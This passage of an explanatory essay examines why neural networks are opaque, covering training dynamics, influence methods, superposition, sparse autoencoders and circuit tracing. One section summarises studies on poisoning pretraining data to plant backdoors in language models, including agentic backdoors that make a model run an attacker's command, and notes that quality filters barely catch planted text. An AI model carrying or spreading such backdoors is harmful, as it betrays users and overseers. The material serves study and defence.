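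A better reply is that ARC asks for more than he does. Its researchers want to explain why a network succeeds by deducing its accuracy from its structure, at least as efficiently as they could estimate it by trying random inputs. They set an even higher standard for full understanding.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes a similar difference in work on simulations. Humphreys stresses the number of steps, while Eric Winsberg calls climate models opaque to the extent that modellers do not fully understand which features of the models account for their successes and failures. A short calculation could be opaque in Winsberg's sense. Søgaard might therefore accept a description of the 432-parameter network that is too rough for ARC, but ARC did not have even a rough description of most of the network's units.

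How we interpret the evidence from larger models also depends on what counts as an explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes how researchers broke down one language task in GPT-2 Small into recognisable steps, such as detecting a repeated name. GPT-2 Small has over a hundred million parameters, but the researchers were explaining only one narrow behaviour. According to the survey, there is a substantial gap between this and explaining reasoning or planning in the largest current systems.

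### Lack of modularity

A system is modular if its parts affect one another only through a few known connections, so people can study each part by itself. Reviewers can divide up a large program because it is modular, and the five units that ARC worked out formed a nearly isolated group. Perhaps networks are opaque because they lack modularity, whatever their size.

By Søgaard's test, lack of modularity is also not sufficient on its own to make a network opaque. In ARC's 10-parameter network, both units feed into each other and into both outputs, so it has no separable parts, yet ARC understands it fully. Size and dense interaction together seem a more likely source of opacity than either alone.

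Søgaard considers the objection that opacity comes from several properties together. He replies that some networks lack one or more of the five properties. He adds that other methods combine size, parameters without defined meaning and incremental training, and that people usually consider some of these methods transparent. One is the online random forest, a collection of decision trees that changes as new data arrive. But this does not settle the matter, because dense interaction was not one of his five properties. His example is also weakened by his own verdict that a large enough forest would be inference-opaque.

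He could say instead that modularity helps because it reduces size. Once a reviewer has checked a 200-line function that sorts a list, she can remember it as "sorts the list" and forget the 200 lines. On this view, a model's opacity depends on how short an adequate description of it can be.

This fits his account of how to reduce inference-opacity, which is that researchers should look for a smaller model to stand in for the network, and balance its size against how far its outputs differ from the original's. He compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings* on one page or half a page, since the shorter summary has to leave out more. Pruning alone is not enough. Researchers can sometimes remove 19 out of 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000.

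The reply saves the claim about size by redefining "size" as the length of a model's description. A model with a million parameters might have a shorter description than one with 432, so an auditor could no longer judge a model's opacity from its parameter count.

### What "upon inspection" allows

Both of Søgaard's definitions contain the words "upon inspection", but he does not say whether experts may use tools. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a 2022 study of small transformers that had learned clock arithmetic, in which 10 plus 3 is 1. Researchers found that the networks represented numbers as angles and added the angles. The method is simple once pointed out, but someone who only read through the weights would probably not notice it.

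If inspection means reading without tools, these transformers look like small models that are inference-opaque, which counts against the bold hypothesis. If it includes tools, the transformers are no longer a problem for him, but the 432-parameter network still may be, because ARC did analyse it mathematically. Larger networks could also stop being opaque, without changing size, if someone invents a better tool. That has not happened in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an "interpretability gap", in which methods for explaining models have improved more slowly than the models have.

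Søgaard can allow at least pen and paper, since he calls small models transparent partly because people can compute them by hand. His discussion of smaller stand-in models suggests that he could also treat more powerful tools as a way to reduce opacity. Tools would then help as a microscope does with bacteria, which remain invisible to the naked eye. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), which Søgaard co-wrote, describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as explaining networks by uncovering their causal mechanisms, so he presumably thinks that explanations found with tools are real explanations.

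On that reading, "inference-opaque" describes what experts can learn from a model before they analyse it. For auditing, it would be more useful to include what they can learn with analysis tools and to say when the judgement was made, as Humphreys' definition already requires. The clock-arithmetic networks stopped being opaque when researchers worked out the method they used, although their weights had not changed.

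## How training obscures what a model learned from its data

Researchers can work out what method a trained network uses and still not know how its training data led to that method. If the hospital's vendor handed over its training code, the patient records in the order the program read them, the random starting values, and a log of every weight after every update, an engineer could repeat the whole training run. She still might not be able to say why the network came to rely on the time of a blood test.

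Stein and Raidl call this problem learning opacity, meaning that we don't understand how the weights change during training. The term is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity because it also covers questions such as why one run converges quickly and another never does. They compare machine learning with the study of complex natural systems. A meteorologist cannot measure the atmosphere exactly, and her equations may be wrong. A machine learning researcher has neither problem, because the training program describes the process completely, but she still lacks what the philosopher Johannes Lenhard calls pragmatic understanding, the ability to steer a process and to predict roughly what it will do without carrying out the calculation.

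A full log of GPT-3's weights during training would contain 175 billion values for each of roughly a hundred thousand updates, or more than 10^16 numbers. It would record exactly when each weight changed and by how much, but not how those changes relate to anything the model can do.

### The update rule

Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties of training: sensitivity to the starting weights, feedback, and sensitivity to the training data. The rule for updating a single weight contains all of them:

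wᵢ(n+1) = wᵢ(n) − ε × gᵢ(w(n), x, y)

This is the same gradient-descent step as before, with learning rate ε and gradient gᵢ for weight i. It now also shows that the gradient depends on all the weights after n updates, written w(n), and on a training example x with its right answer y.

The rule starts from initial weights w(0), and each later step builds on the one before. The feedback arises because the gradient gᵢ depends on every weight in the network, so a change to one weight affects its own later gradients through the others. The data enter through x and y, so different examples, or the same examples in a different order, can change the path the weights take.

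### Two runs of a two-weight network

A network with one unit and two weights, a and b, can show these effects. The first input is 1 if a patient's blood result was abnormal and 0 if it was normal. The second is 1 if the doctor ordered the test at night and 0 if she ordered it during the day. The unit has no bias, and its activation function squares the weighted sum of its inputs.

The training data consist of one patient, who had an abnormal result from a night-time test and was later readmitted, so the right output is 1. For this patient the network outputs (a + b)², and the squared error is ((a + b)² − 1)². Both weights have the same gradient, 4(a + b)((a + b)² − 1). The table shows two runs with a learning rate of 0.05, from starting points that differ by 0.01 in each weight.

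| Updates | Run A: a and b | Run B: a and b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 and −0.490 | 0.490 and −0.500 |
| 1 | 0.502 and −0.488 | 0.488 and −0.502 |
| 10 | 0.636 and −0.354 | 0.354 and −0.636 |
| 20 | 0.995 and 0.005 | −0.005 and −0.995 |

In run A the two weights start with a sum of 0.01, so the gradient is about −0.04 and both weights rise by 0.002. In run B the sum is −0.01 and both weights fall by 0.002. Each update moves the sum further from zero, which makes the next update larger, until the sum reaches 1 in run A and −1 in run B.

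Both networks now give the right answer for the training patient, and their losses are almost zero. But network A has learned to rely on the blood result, and network B on the time of the test. For a new patient with an abnormal result from a daytime test, network A outputs 0.99 and network B outputs 0.00. For a patient with a normal result from a night-time test, the outputs are reversed.

Adding one record to the training data removes the difference. Suppose the program also trains on a patient who had a normal result from a night-time test and was not readmitted, and that each update uses the sum of the two losses. After 20 updates, a is about 0.94 or 0.95 and b is about 0.05 or 0.06 in both runs, so both networks rely on the blood result.

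In the original example, anyone can predict the outcome by checking whether the starting weights add up to more or less than zero. This is pragmatic understanding in Lenhard's sense. Nobody has a comparable rule for a network with fifty million weights.

### Sensitivity in full-size networks

Stein and Raidl are more cautious about real networks than the two-weight example might suggest. They think the exact starting values matter less than the initialisation strategy, meaning the probability distribution from which the program draws them. They cite a 2015 study by He and colleagues, in which a network learned a classification task under one strategy but not under another, although the distributions differed in only one parameter. An earlier study by Glorot and Bengio found that test error differed by up to 12 per cent between strategies.

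In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the weights' exact values more directly. They copied a partly trained network, slightly altered the copy's weights, and trained both versions on the same examples in the same order, with all other randomness removed. Early in training, altering a single weight reliably made the two runs diverge towards distinct solutions. The networks still performed similarly, so an auditor who compared only their scores could miss the difference.

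Small changes to the data can also have large effects. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment by Koh and Liang in which a change to one training image, too slight for anyone to see, reversed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. The order of the examples matters too. Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise shapes, first on simple ones such as squares and circles and then on more varied ones. Its performance on new images depended on when they switched.

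Weights feed back on one another during training, so researchers have no manageable formula for the path training takes in a realistic network. They generalise from experiments instead, which brings in the ordinary problems of statistics. Stein and Raidl mention vaguely defined concepts, experiments that favour the result the researchers hoped for, and findings that other groups could not reproduce.

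### Whether this opacity can be removed

Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible". They argue that the three properties are fundamental to how networks learn, so removing them would produce a different kind of learning. This is true of sensitivity to data, because a network that ended up the same whatever its training data would have learned nothing from it.

But people can learn to understand the effects of a process that still has these properties. The two-weight network has all three and is easy to predict. A Naive Bayes classifier is sensitive to its training data by design, but a reader can still trace every word score to a count. Stein and Raidl themselves discuss a predator-prey model that describes how the two populations rise and fall, although nobody can write a formula for each animal. They suggest that researchers might look for similar large-scale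 descriptions of training.

Kwok and colleagues found that sensitivity to small changes faded quickly as training went on, and that differences between runs did not grow exponentially. Wider or shallower networks were more stable, and so were networks trained with a learning rate that rose gradually at the start. Networks that had already been trained once were far more stable than new ones, though more of this pre-training made some language models less stable. These measures reduced the sensitivity near the start of training without replacing gradient descent, but none eliminated it.

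The claim is therefore most plausible for the detailed history of individual weights. It is much less certain for the broader questions an auditor is likely to ask, such as why a network relied on the time of a test. They are right to use the word "may" in their conclusion, because they give reasons why training is hard to understand but do not prove that nobody could understand it.

### The time it takes to read the data

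The two-weight example has only one patient, so a careful person would notice that every patient with an abnormal result had also had a night-time test. The training data for a large language model are too big for anyone to check this way. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "beyond what humans can scrutinize". Dolma, an openly documented corpus that the paper cites, contains three trillion tokens.

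Reading Dolma would take one person about 17,000 years without a break, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute and tokens that average three-quarters of a word. A team of 17,000 people reading nonstop could finish in about a year, but each would have read only a tiny part, and a pattern spread thinly over the corpus might not stand out to any of them.

Programs can search the whole corpus quickly, but somebody has to specify what to search for. An engineer who already suspects that the hospital's network relies on the time of a blood test can count how often night-time tests and readmissions occur together. Without that suspicion, she would have to check a huge number of possible patterns. Even if she found a pattern in the data, that would not prove that the network had learned it, as run A showed.

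### Tracing an output to training examples

Influence methods, also called training data attribution, aim to identify the training examples responsible for a model's output. The most direct approach is leave-one-out retraining, which *f-INE* (2025) describes as measuring the effect of removing a single item from the training data. A researcher trains the model once with the item and once without it, then compares the outputs. Testing every document in a corpus of millions this way would mean training the model millions of times.

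Most influence methods therefore estimate the effect without retraining. Some compare gradients, counting a training example as helpful if the update that lowers the loss on it would also lower the loss on the output in question, and as harmful if that update would raise the loss on the output. Influence functions also use the curvature of the loss around the final weights to estimate how those weights would have shifted if one example had counted slightly more.

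Even exact retraining can give contradictory answers about a record's influence. In the two-weight example, including the additional patient's record changes the output for someone with an abnormal result from a daytime test. The record lowers that output from 0.99 to 0.90 when training starts from run A's initial weights, but raises it from 0.00 to 0.88 when training starts from run B's.

A method that only compared gradients would miss both effects. The additional patient's record has a gradient for b but none for a, and the output in question depends only on a, so the comparison gives exactly zero at every update. Yet in run B his record determined what the network learned, because it changed b, which then changed the gradient for a.

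Real networks need not behave so badly, and researchers have tried to measure how much reruns differ. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) examines the standard test of influence methods.

1. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data.
2. They train the model several times on each subset, with different random choices, and average the outputs.
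3. They ask the influence method to predict those outputs.
4. They calculate how well the predicted ranking of the subsets agrees with the actual one.

The test requires so much retraining that it is limited to small models. Vary and colleagues compare how much an output varies between training reruns on the same subset with how much its average varies from one subset to another. For a small image classifier, the variance between reruns was typically 3.43 times the variance between subsets. The ratio was 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text.

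Random variation of this size can make a good influence method look poor. If λ is the ratio and R is the number of runs per subset, the measured correlation equals the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R). With a ratio of 3.43, a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with a single run per subset, and 0.77 if five runs were averaged. For GPT-2, a perfect method would score about 0.85 even with a single run.

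*f-INE* reports large discrepancies between influence scores from different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) found better agreement for models that work on tables of data. Four influence methods scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on the paper's measure of stability across seeds and saved versions of a model. Grouping the training examples by the process that generated them raised the scores slightly, to between 0.72 and 0.91. But two methods could each give stable results and still disagree about which examples mattered, because they define influence differently.

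*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) accounts for randomness in training by treating the trained model as one draw from a range of possible models. A researcher can then ask how a training example changes the average or the spread of outputs over many runs. This question is precise, but it may not be the auditor's. The hospital uses one particular network, and its doctors want to know what caused that network's mistake, not what would happen on average if the vendor retrained it a hundred times.

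### How many poisoned documents it takes

Training data are hard to check, which matters most when somebody has tampered with them. Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data to change what a model learns. An attacker may use it to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more data, so on that assumption an attacker would need to plant more documents to poison them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested whether the number of documents needed does grow with model size.

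They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

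A hundred documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 worked about equally well at every model size, although the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which a person could read in 21 hours at the speed assumed above. The table compares this total with the standard amount of training text for each model.

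| Parameters | Training tokens | Time to read them all | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 68 years | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 230 years | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 800 years | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 1,480 years | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the greater amount of clean text. They found a similar pattern with another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They also found it when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a basic model into an assistant. In the fine-tuning experiments, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed.

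### Why larger corpora are harder to screen

If the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, they become harder to find as the corpus grows. Suppose that documents average 1,000 tokens and an inspector reads 10,000 of them, chosen at random. She has about a 19 per cent chance of reading at least one of the 250 poisoned documents in the smallest model's corpus, and about a 1 per cent chance in the largest model's. In a corpus of three trillion tokens, her chance would be less than 0.1 per cent if 250 documents were still enough, though nobody has shown that they would be at that scale.

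Automatic filters can check every document, but they have to catch nearly all the planted ones. If an attacker planted 10,000 documents and needed 250 to get through, the filter would have to catch more than 97.5 per cent of them. A larger corpus draws on more sources, which gives attackers more places to plant documents, while the number that must get through stays the same. A stricter filter would also discard more harmless text.

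Existing filters are mostly not designed to detect planted text. Graf and colleagues simulated planted comments on web pages and ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, a later corpus in the Dolma series. These filters, which are designed to detect poor-quality text, removed about 94 per cent of the pages with planted comments and about 93 per cent of those with ordinary comments, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

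### What the poisoning experiments leave open

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training developers give a model before release. They tested simple behaviours in models with up to 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models have. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

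Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and included the later stages of training. They trained models to act as agents that run commands on a computer, with a backdoor that made them run an attacker's command. Poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of the initial training data, and all the later training data were clean. They gave each model 32 attempts at each test prompt. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the backdoor worked at least once on 13 per cent of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52 per cent for the 1.7-billion model and 93 per cent for the 4-billion model.

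This suggests that larger models are more vulnerable, but it does not show that 250 documents would be enough for such an attack. By Hu and colleagues' proportions, 0.1 per cent of their corpus is about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with only 2,500 documents and the less effective trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts. Even 2,500 is ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish.

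Graf and colleagues found that size had the opposite effect. They poisoned data to make models favour one company over its competitor, without using a trigger. Before fine-tuning, the poison had a clear effect on models of every size they tested. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 per cent.

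The two results may be compatible. Clean fine-tuning may be better at correcting a general preference than at removing a backdoor, because the preference can affect many ordinary answers, while the backdoor's trigger never appears in the clean data. The studies also used different model sizes and training methods, so neither can settle how poisoning scales in general. The share of bad data still matters for other kinds of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates a model's loss of quality on clean text to the percentage of corrupted tokens, and finds that the relation depends on the model's size and how far training has gone.

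### Larger models can reveal more about their data

Size can also make it easier to find out what was in a model's training data. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents GradAudit, a method for estimating whether a given image and its caption were in the training data of a model that processes both images and text. The method requires white-box access.

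GradAudit computes the gradient that an image and its caption would produce if the model trained on them now. It compares the direction of this gradient with the average direction for examples the auditor knows were in the training data. Zhu and colleagues expect training examples to match the average more closely, because training has already adjusted the weights to them. The method ignores parts of the gradient that don't distinguish examples known to be in the training data from examples known to be absent from it.

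The researchers tested the method on three sizes of Qwen2-VL, which they had fine-tuned on medical images. The scores below give the probability that the method ranks a random training example above a random example that was not in the training data, so guessing would score 0.5. ModRényi is an older method that uses only the model's outputs.

| Model size | GradAudit | ModRényi |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.802 | 0.550 |
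| 3 billion | 0.829 | 0.636 |
| 7 billion | 0.878 | 0.724 |

Both methods improved with model size, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to larger models memorising more of their training data. The trend comes from one family of models and one set of images, using fine-tuning data that the models had seen recently. On data from the much longer initial training, GradAudit scored only 0.661 and 0.637 for two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It scored above 0.8 for some far smaller models, but these had different designs and training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

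A score of 0.8 is also weaker evidence about any single image than it may seem. When Zhu and colleagues set GradAudit to wrongly flag at most 5 per cent of images outside the training data, it identified only 14.5 per cent of the medical images that the smallest Qwen2-VL model had trained on.

GradAudit is most useful to an outsider who can examine a model's weights but not its training data. A developer with good records, which the law may require, can look up whether an image was in the training data. Neither method would explain how that image affected the model. They also would not help much in finding unknown poisoned documents, because the auditor needs a suspect document before she can check whether the model trained on it.

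## Why the internal parts of a network resist labelling

An auditor who cannot trace a fault to the training data can still look for it inside the finished network. The obvious approach is to examine each unit and write down what it does. The hospital's engineers could record every unit's activation for thousands of patients and hope to find one unit for kidney disease and another for night-time blood tests.

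Labelling individual units rarely works in language models, because a typical unit is polysemantic, meaning it is active for several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that some units in image networks match a single recognisable thing, such as a curve, but that clean matches seem rare in large language models. The paper's explanation, on which much later work builds, is that a network can store more features than it has units.

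### Three features in two units

A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that corresponds to something a person can name. Elhage and colleagues treat each feature as a direction. In a layer with two units, the two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and a feature is an arrow on that plane. If several features are present, their arrows add up.

Superposition means storing more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, which forces some of the features to overlap. If features are drawn as arrows on a flat sheet, two arrows can lie at right angles, so that neither affects the reading of the other. A third arrow cannot be at right angles to both, so it affects the reading of at least one of them.

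Suppose a hospital's network has to store three facts about a patient in two units, whose activations can be negative. It can represent each fact as a direction in the plane of the two activations, with the three directions 120 degrees apart.

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 1 | 0 |
| Recent surgery | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Night-time test | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A unit in the next layer reads a feature back by using that feature's row as its weights, with no bias, and its activation function sets negative totals to zero. A patient with only kidney disease has activations of 1 and 0. The totals are 1 for kidney disease and −0.5 for each of the other features, so the final readings are correctly 1, 0 and 0. The totals of −0.5 are interference, the effect of one feature on the reading of another. The activation function removes the interference for this patient but cannot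 do so for every patient.

| What the patient has | Activations | Readings (kidney, surgery, night) |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 1 and 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Kidney disease and surgery | 0.5 and 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The third patient looks exactly like one who has none of the three. No simple label fits unit 1, because its activation is −0.5 both after surgery and after a night-time test.

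How well superposition works depends on how often the features occur together. If each occurs independently in 5 per cent of patients, two or more coincide in only 0.7 per cent, and the average squared error is about 0.004. If the network instead gave kidney disease and surgery a unit each and always guessed 5 per cent for the night-time test, the error would be about 0.048. But if each feature occurred in half of all patients, superposition would have an error of 0.56, compared with 0.25 for separate units and a constant guess of 50 per cent.

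Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two units, and found that the number of features stored depended on how often they were absent. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

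Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their interference is positive, about 0.31, and passes through the activation function. A bias of −0.31 would cancel it, but would also lower the reading of a feature that is present from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes this shrinkage as a general side effect of suppressing interference.

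### How long the list of features could be

If superposition is the right account, a complete list of features would be longer than the list of units, possibly much longer. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. The number of features a network can compute with is smaller. According to *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026), theoretical results suggest a limit of roughly d² features for a layer of width d, ignoring logarithmic factors. For GPT-3's width of 12,288, d² is about 151 million. Reading that many labels at five seconds each would take about 24 years without a break. However, the limit applies to an ideally trained layer, and nobody knows how close GPT-3 comes to it.

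The individual units of a network may have no separate meanings to label. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that researchers have no good prior reason to believe that individual units carry discrete, meaningful contents. If every unit takes part in representing everything, a change to one weight alters every representation a little. He also rejects the reply that the contents exist but are too complex for people to grasp, because that claim needs at least as much support as the claim that units carry such contents at all.

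Elhage and colleagues' preferred working definition of a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, though they admit this is slightly circular. The definition does not require features to be understandable, so some may have no name in any human language, and an auditor could find one without being able to label it. They also say it is "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. The dispute is partly empirical, and researchers have mainly used sparse autoencoders to look for features in real networks.

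### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It works as follows.

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. Each record is a list x of d numbers.
2. The autoencoder expands x into a longer list, or code, z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The code has D entries, and D is much larger than d.
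3. A penalty on the size of the entries pushes most of them to zero, so that each x has to make do with a few.
4. The autoencoder reconstructs the activations from the code as x̂ = W₂z + b₂. Each column of W₂ is a direction, and so a candidate feature.
5. Somebody, or another language model, looks at the texts on which an entry is most active and writes a label for it.

Training minimises the loss L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|zᵢ|. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. Researchers choose λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries of the code, z.

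The penalty helps separate features, but it can also create false ones. In the three-feature example, a patient with kidney disease and recent surgery has activations of 0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder with one entry for each feature reconstructs them by setting two entries to 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If it has a spare entry, it can learn an arrow that points at those activations and set only that entry to 1, for a penalty of λ. It would then have a single entry for "kidney disease with surgery", although the network stores the two as separate features.

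In large models the codes are long. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, mention that typical sparse autoencoders have millions of entries. Reading a million labels at five seconds each would take one person about 58 days without a break, and that covers one layer. Programs can search the labels, but the auditor needs to know what to search for, as with the training data.

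The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the ways sparse autoencoders go wrong. Some features are never active, and some duplicate others. A general feature may split into several narrow ones, or a narrow feature may absorb cases that belong to a general one. The features can also change with the random seed, so two teams analysing the same layer of the same model may find different features. An auditor who finds no feature for deception in one run therefore cannot conclude that a second run would find none.

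### Testing the method where the answer is known

Researchers don't know the true features of an ordinary model, so they can't check whether an autoencoder has found them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoided this problem by building a language model whose features they could read directly. It has five layers, each with 8,192 feed-forward units, and only the eight most active units in a layer pass on their values for any token. The layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known directions. The team trained the model on simple children's stories and inspected 20 of its units at random. Each was active on something recognisable, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

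They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the middle layer. The conditions were favourable, since its code had exactly the right length and the right number of active entries. Its reconstruction error was only 3.8 per cent, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the activations. But the directions it found matched the true ones poorly. On average, the best match for a true direction had a cosine similarity of 0.465, where 1 would be perfect, which corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees.

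A transcoder, a similar network that predicts the output of a feed-forward block from the block's input, did better. Its error was 1 per cent and its average similarity was 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues found the same ranking with other sparsity levels and other types of autoencoder.

The test shows that a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. The test used only one tiny model with an unusual design, and the result might be better or worse in a large one. The team also trained an ordinary dense block to imitate a sparse one, and each dense unit mixed about 150 of the sparse units. This supports the superposition account in a network that processes real sentences, though the researchers had put the sparse features there themselves.

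Other researchers question whether autoencoders are needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that a model's own feed-forward units give descriptions as sparse as an autoencoder's features. About a hundred units were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. They conclude that automated interpretation can proceed without training an extra network.

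*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a larger difference in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. On average, the researchers traced a task to 226 autoencoder features or 2,242 units, and disabling either set had similar effects. The two findings need not conflict, since such counts depend on the tasks and on the threshold for including a unit. A person could read labels for 226 features in twenty minutes, but those features form about 25,000 pairs that might interact.

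### Checking an automatic label

With millions of features to label, researchers use language models to write the labels and then have to test whether they are accurate. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the passages on which a unit was most active and asked it for a description. They then gave it 20 new passages, half of which had activated the unit, and asked it to identify which ones had, using only the description. Across 100 units from their sparse model, it was right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing.

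That score overstates how well the labels would work on ordinary text. The test used equal numbers of active and silent passages, but on average a unit in the sparse model is active on only about one token in a thousand. If a label was wrong equally often on both kinds of passage, more than 99% of the places it picked out in ordinary text would be false alarms. An auditor could not use such a label to monitor a model, though it might still be a fair description of the unit's function.

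Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, apply a stricter test to single weights. They set a weight to zero, note where the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short program to identify such places. They then restore the weight only at the places the program identifies, and afterwards only at the other places.

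Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only in the labelled places cuts the rise to 0.002, the label accounts for 80 per cent of the effect. If restoring it only in the other places cuts the rise to 0.009, those places account for 10 per cent. The label's score is the smaller of 80 per cent and 90 per cent (100 − 10), so it scores 80 per cent and passes, since the pass mark is 75. A label that covers over half of all positions fails automatically, because the label "everywhere" would otherwise get a perfect score.

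The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed, first on the text the labeller had seen and then reliably over ten samples it had not seen. The sparse models have about 98 or 99 per cent of their weights fixed at zero.

| Model | Same text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
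| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Without a check on new text, about one in eight weights in the dense models would have seemed interpretable, and nearly all of those labels were unreliable. The procedure also generates 100 candidate labels for each weight, which would mean 17.5 trillion candidates for GPT-3. If the results from the dense models carry over, few of those would pass that check.

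Even a label that passes testing describes only when a part of the network matters, not what that part does with its inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that researchers can settle on compelling interpretations that do not match the real computation. The field has no agreed measure for distinguishing these interpretations from accurate ones.

### Tracing a circuit

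Researchers trace circuits to find out what parts of a network do together. A circuit is a group of parts that carries out an identifiable step of the network's computation. Researchers usually start from one behaviour, switch off each part in turn, rank the parts by how much the behaviour degrades, and assemble the smallest set that reproduces it.

Korznikov and colleagues gave their sparse model an unfinished sentence about Jack, who was hungry and went looking for something. The sentence stopped at "to", just before the verb, and the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. With all but 11 units switched off, the probability was still about 0.93. With only those 11 off, it fell to about 0.20, so the thousands of other units also contributed to the prediction. Some of the 11 detected words such as "for" and "something", some tracked a hungry character, and some raised the probability of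 "eat". When the researchers forced the hunger unit to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. In 14 cases, 50 units or fewer recovered at least 95 per cent of the original probability, and the median was 12. However, each circuit explains only one word after one prompt in a model trained on children's stories, and somebody still has to interpret its units.

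Circuits in ordinary models are less tidy. Gao and colleagues summarise a study in which circuits built from autoencoder features needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections. They also describe attribution graphs, which connect transcoder-like features across the layers of a commercial model. These graphs cover many behaviours, but each applies to a single prompt, and they do not fully explain why an attention head attends where it does. Gao and colleagues also worry that such methods simplify away computations that researchers only partly understand, so a circuit may reflect the chosen simplification as well as the model.

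The search takes more computing time in larger models, because each experiment requires running the model again with some part of it switched off. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) instead estimates the connections between features statistically from recorded activations. This is faster, but it gives weaker evidence of causation than an experiment does.

### Training a network with fewer connections

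If dense connections are the problem, a developer could train a network without them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The circuits they traced for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss.

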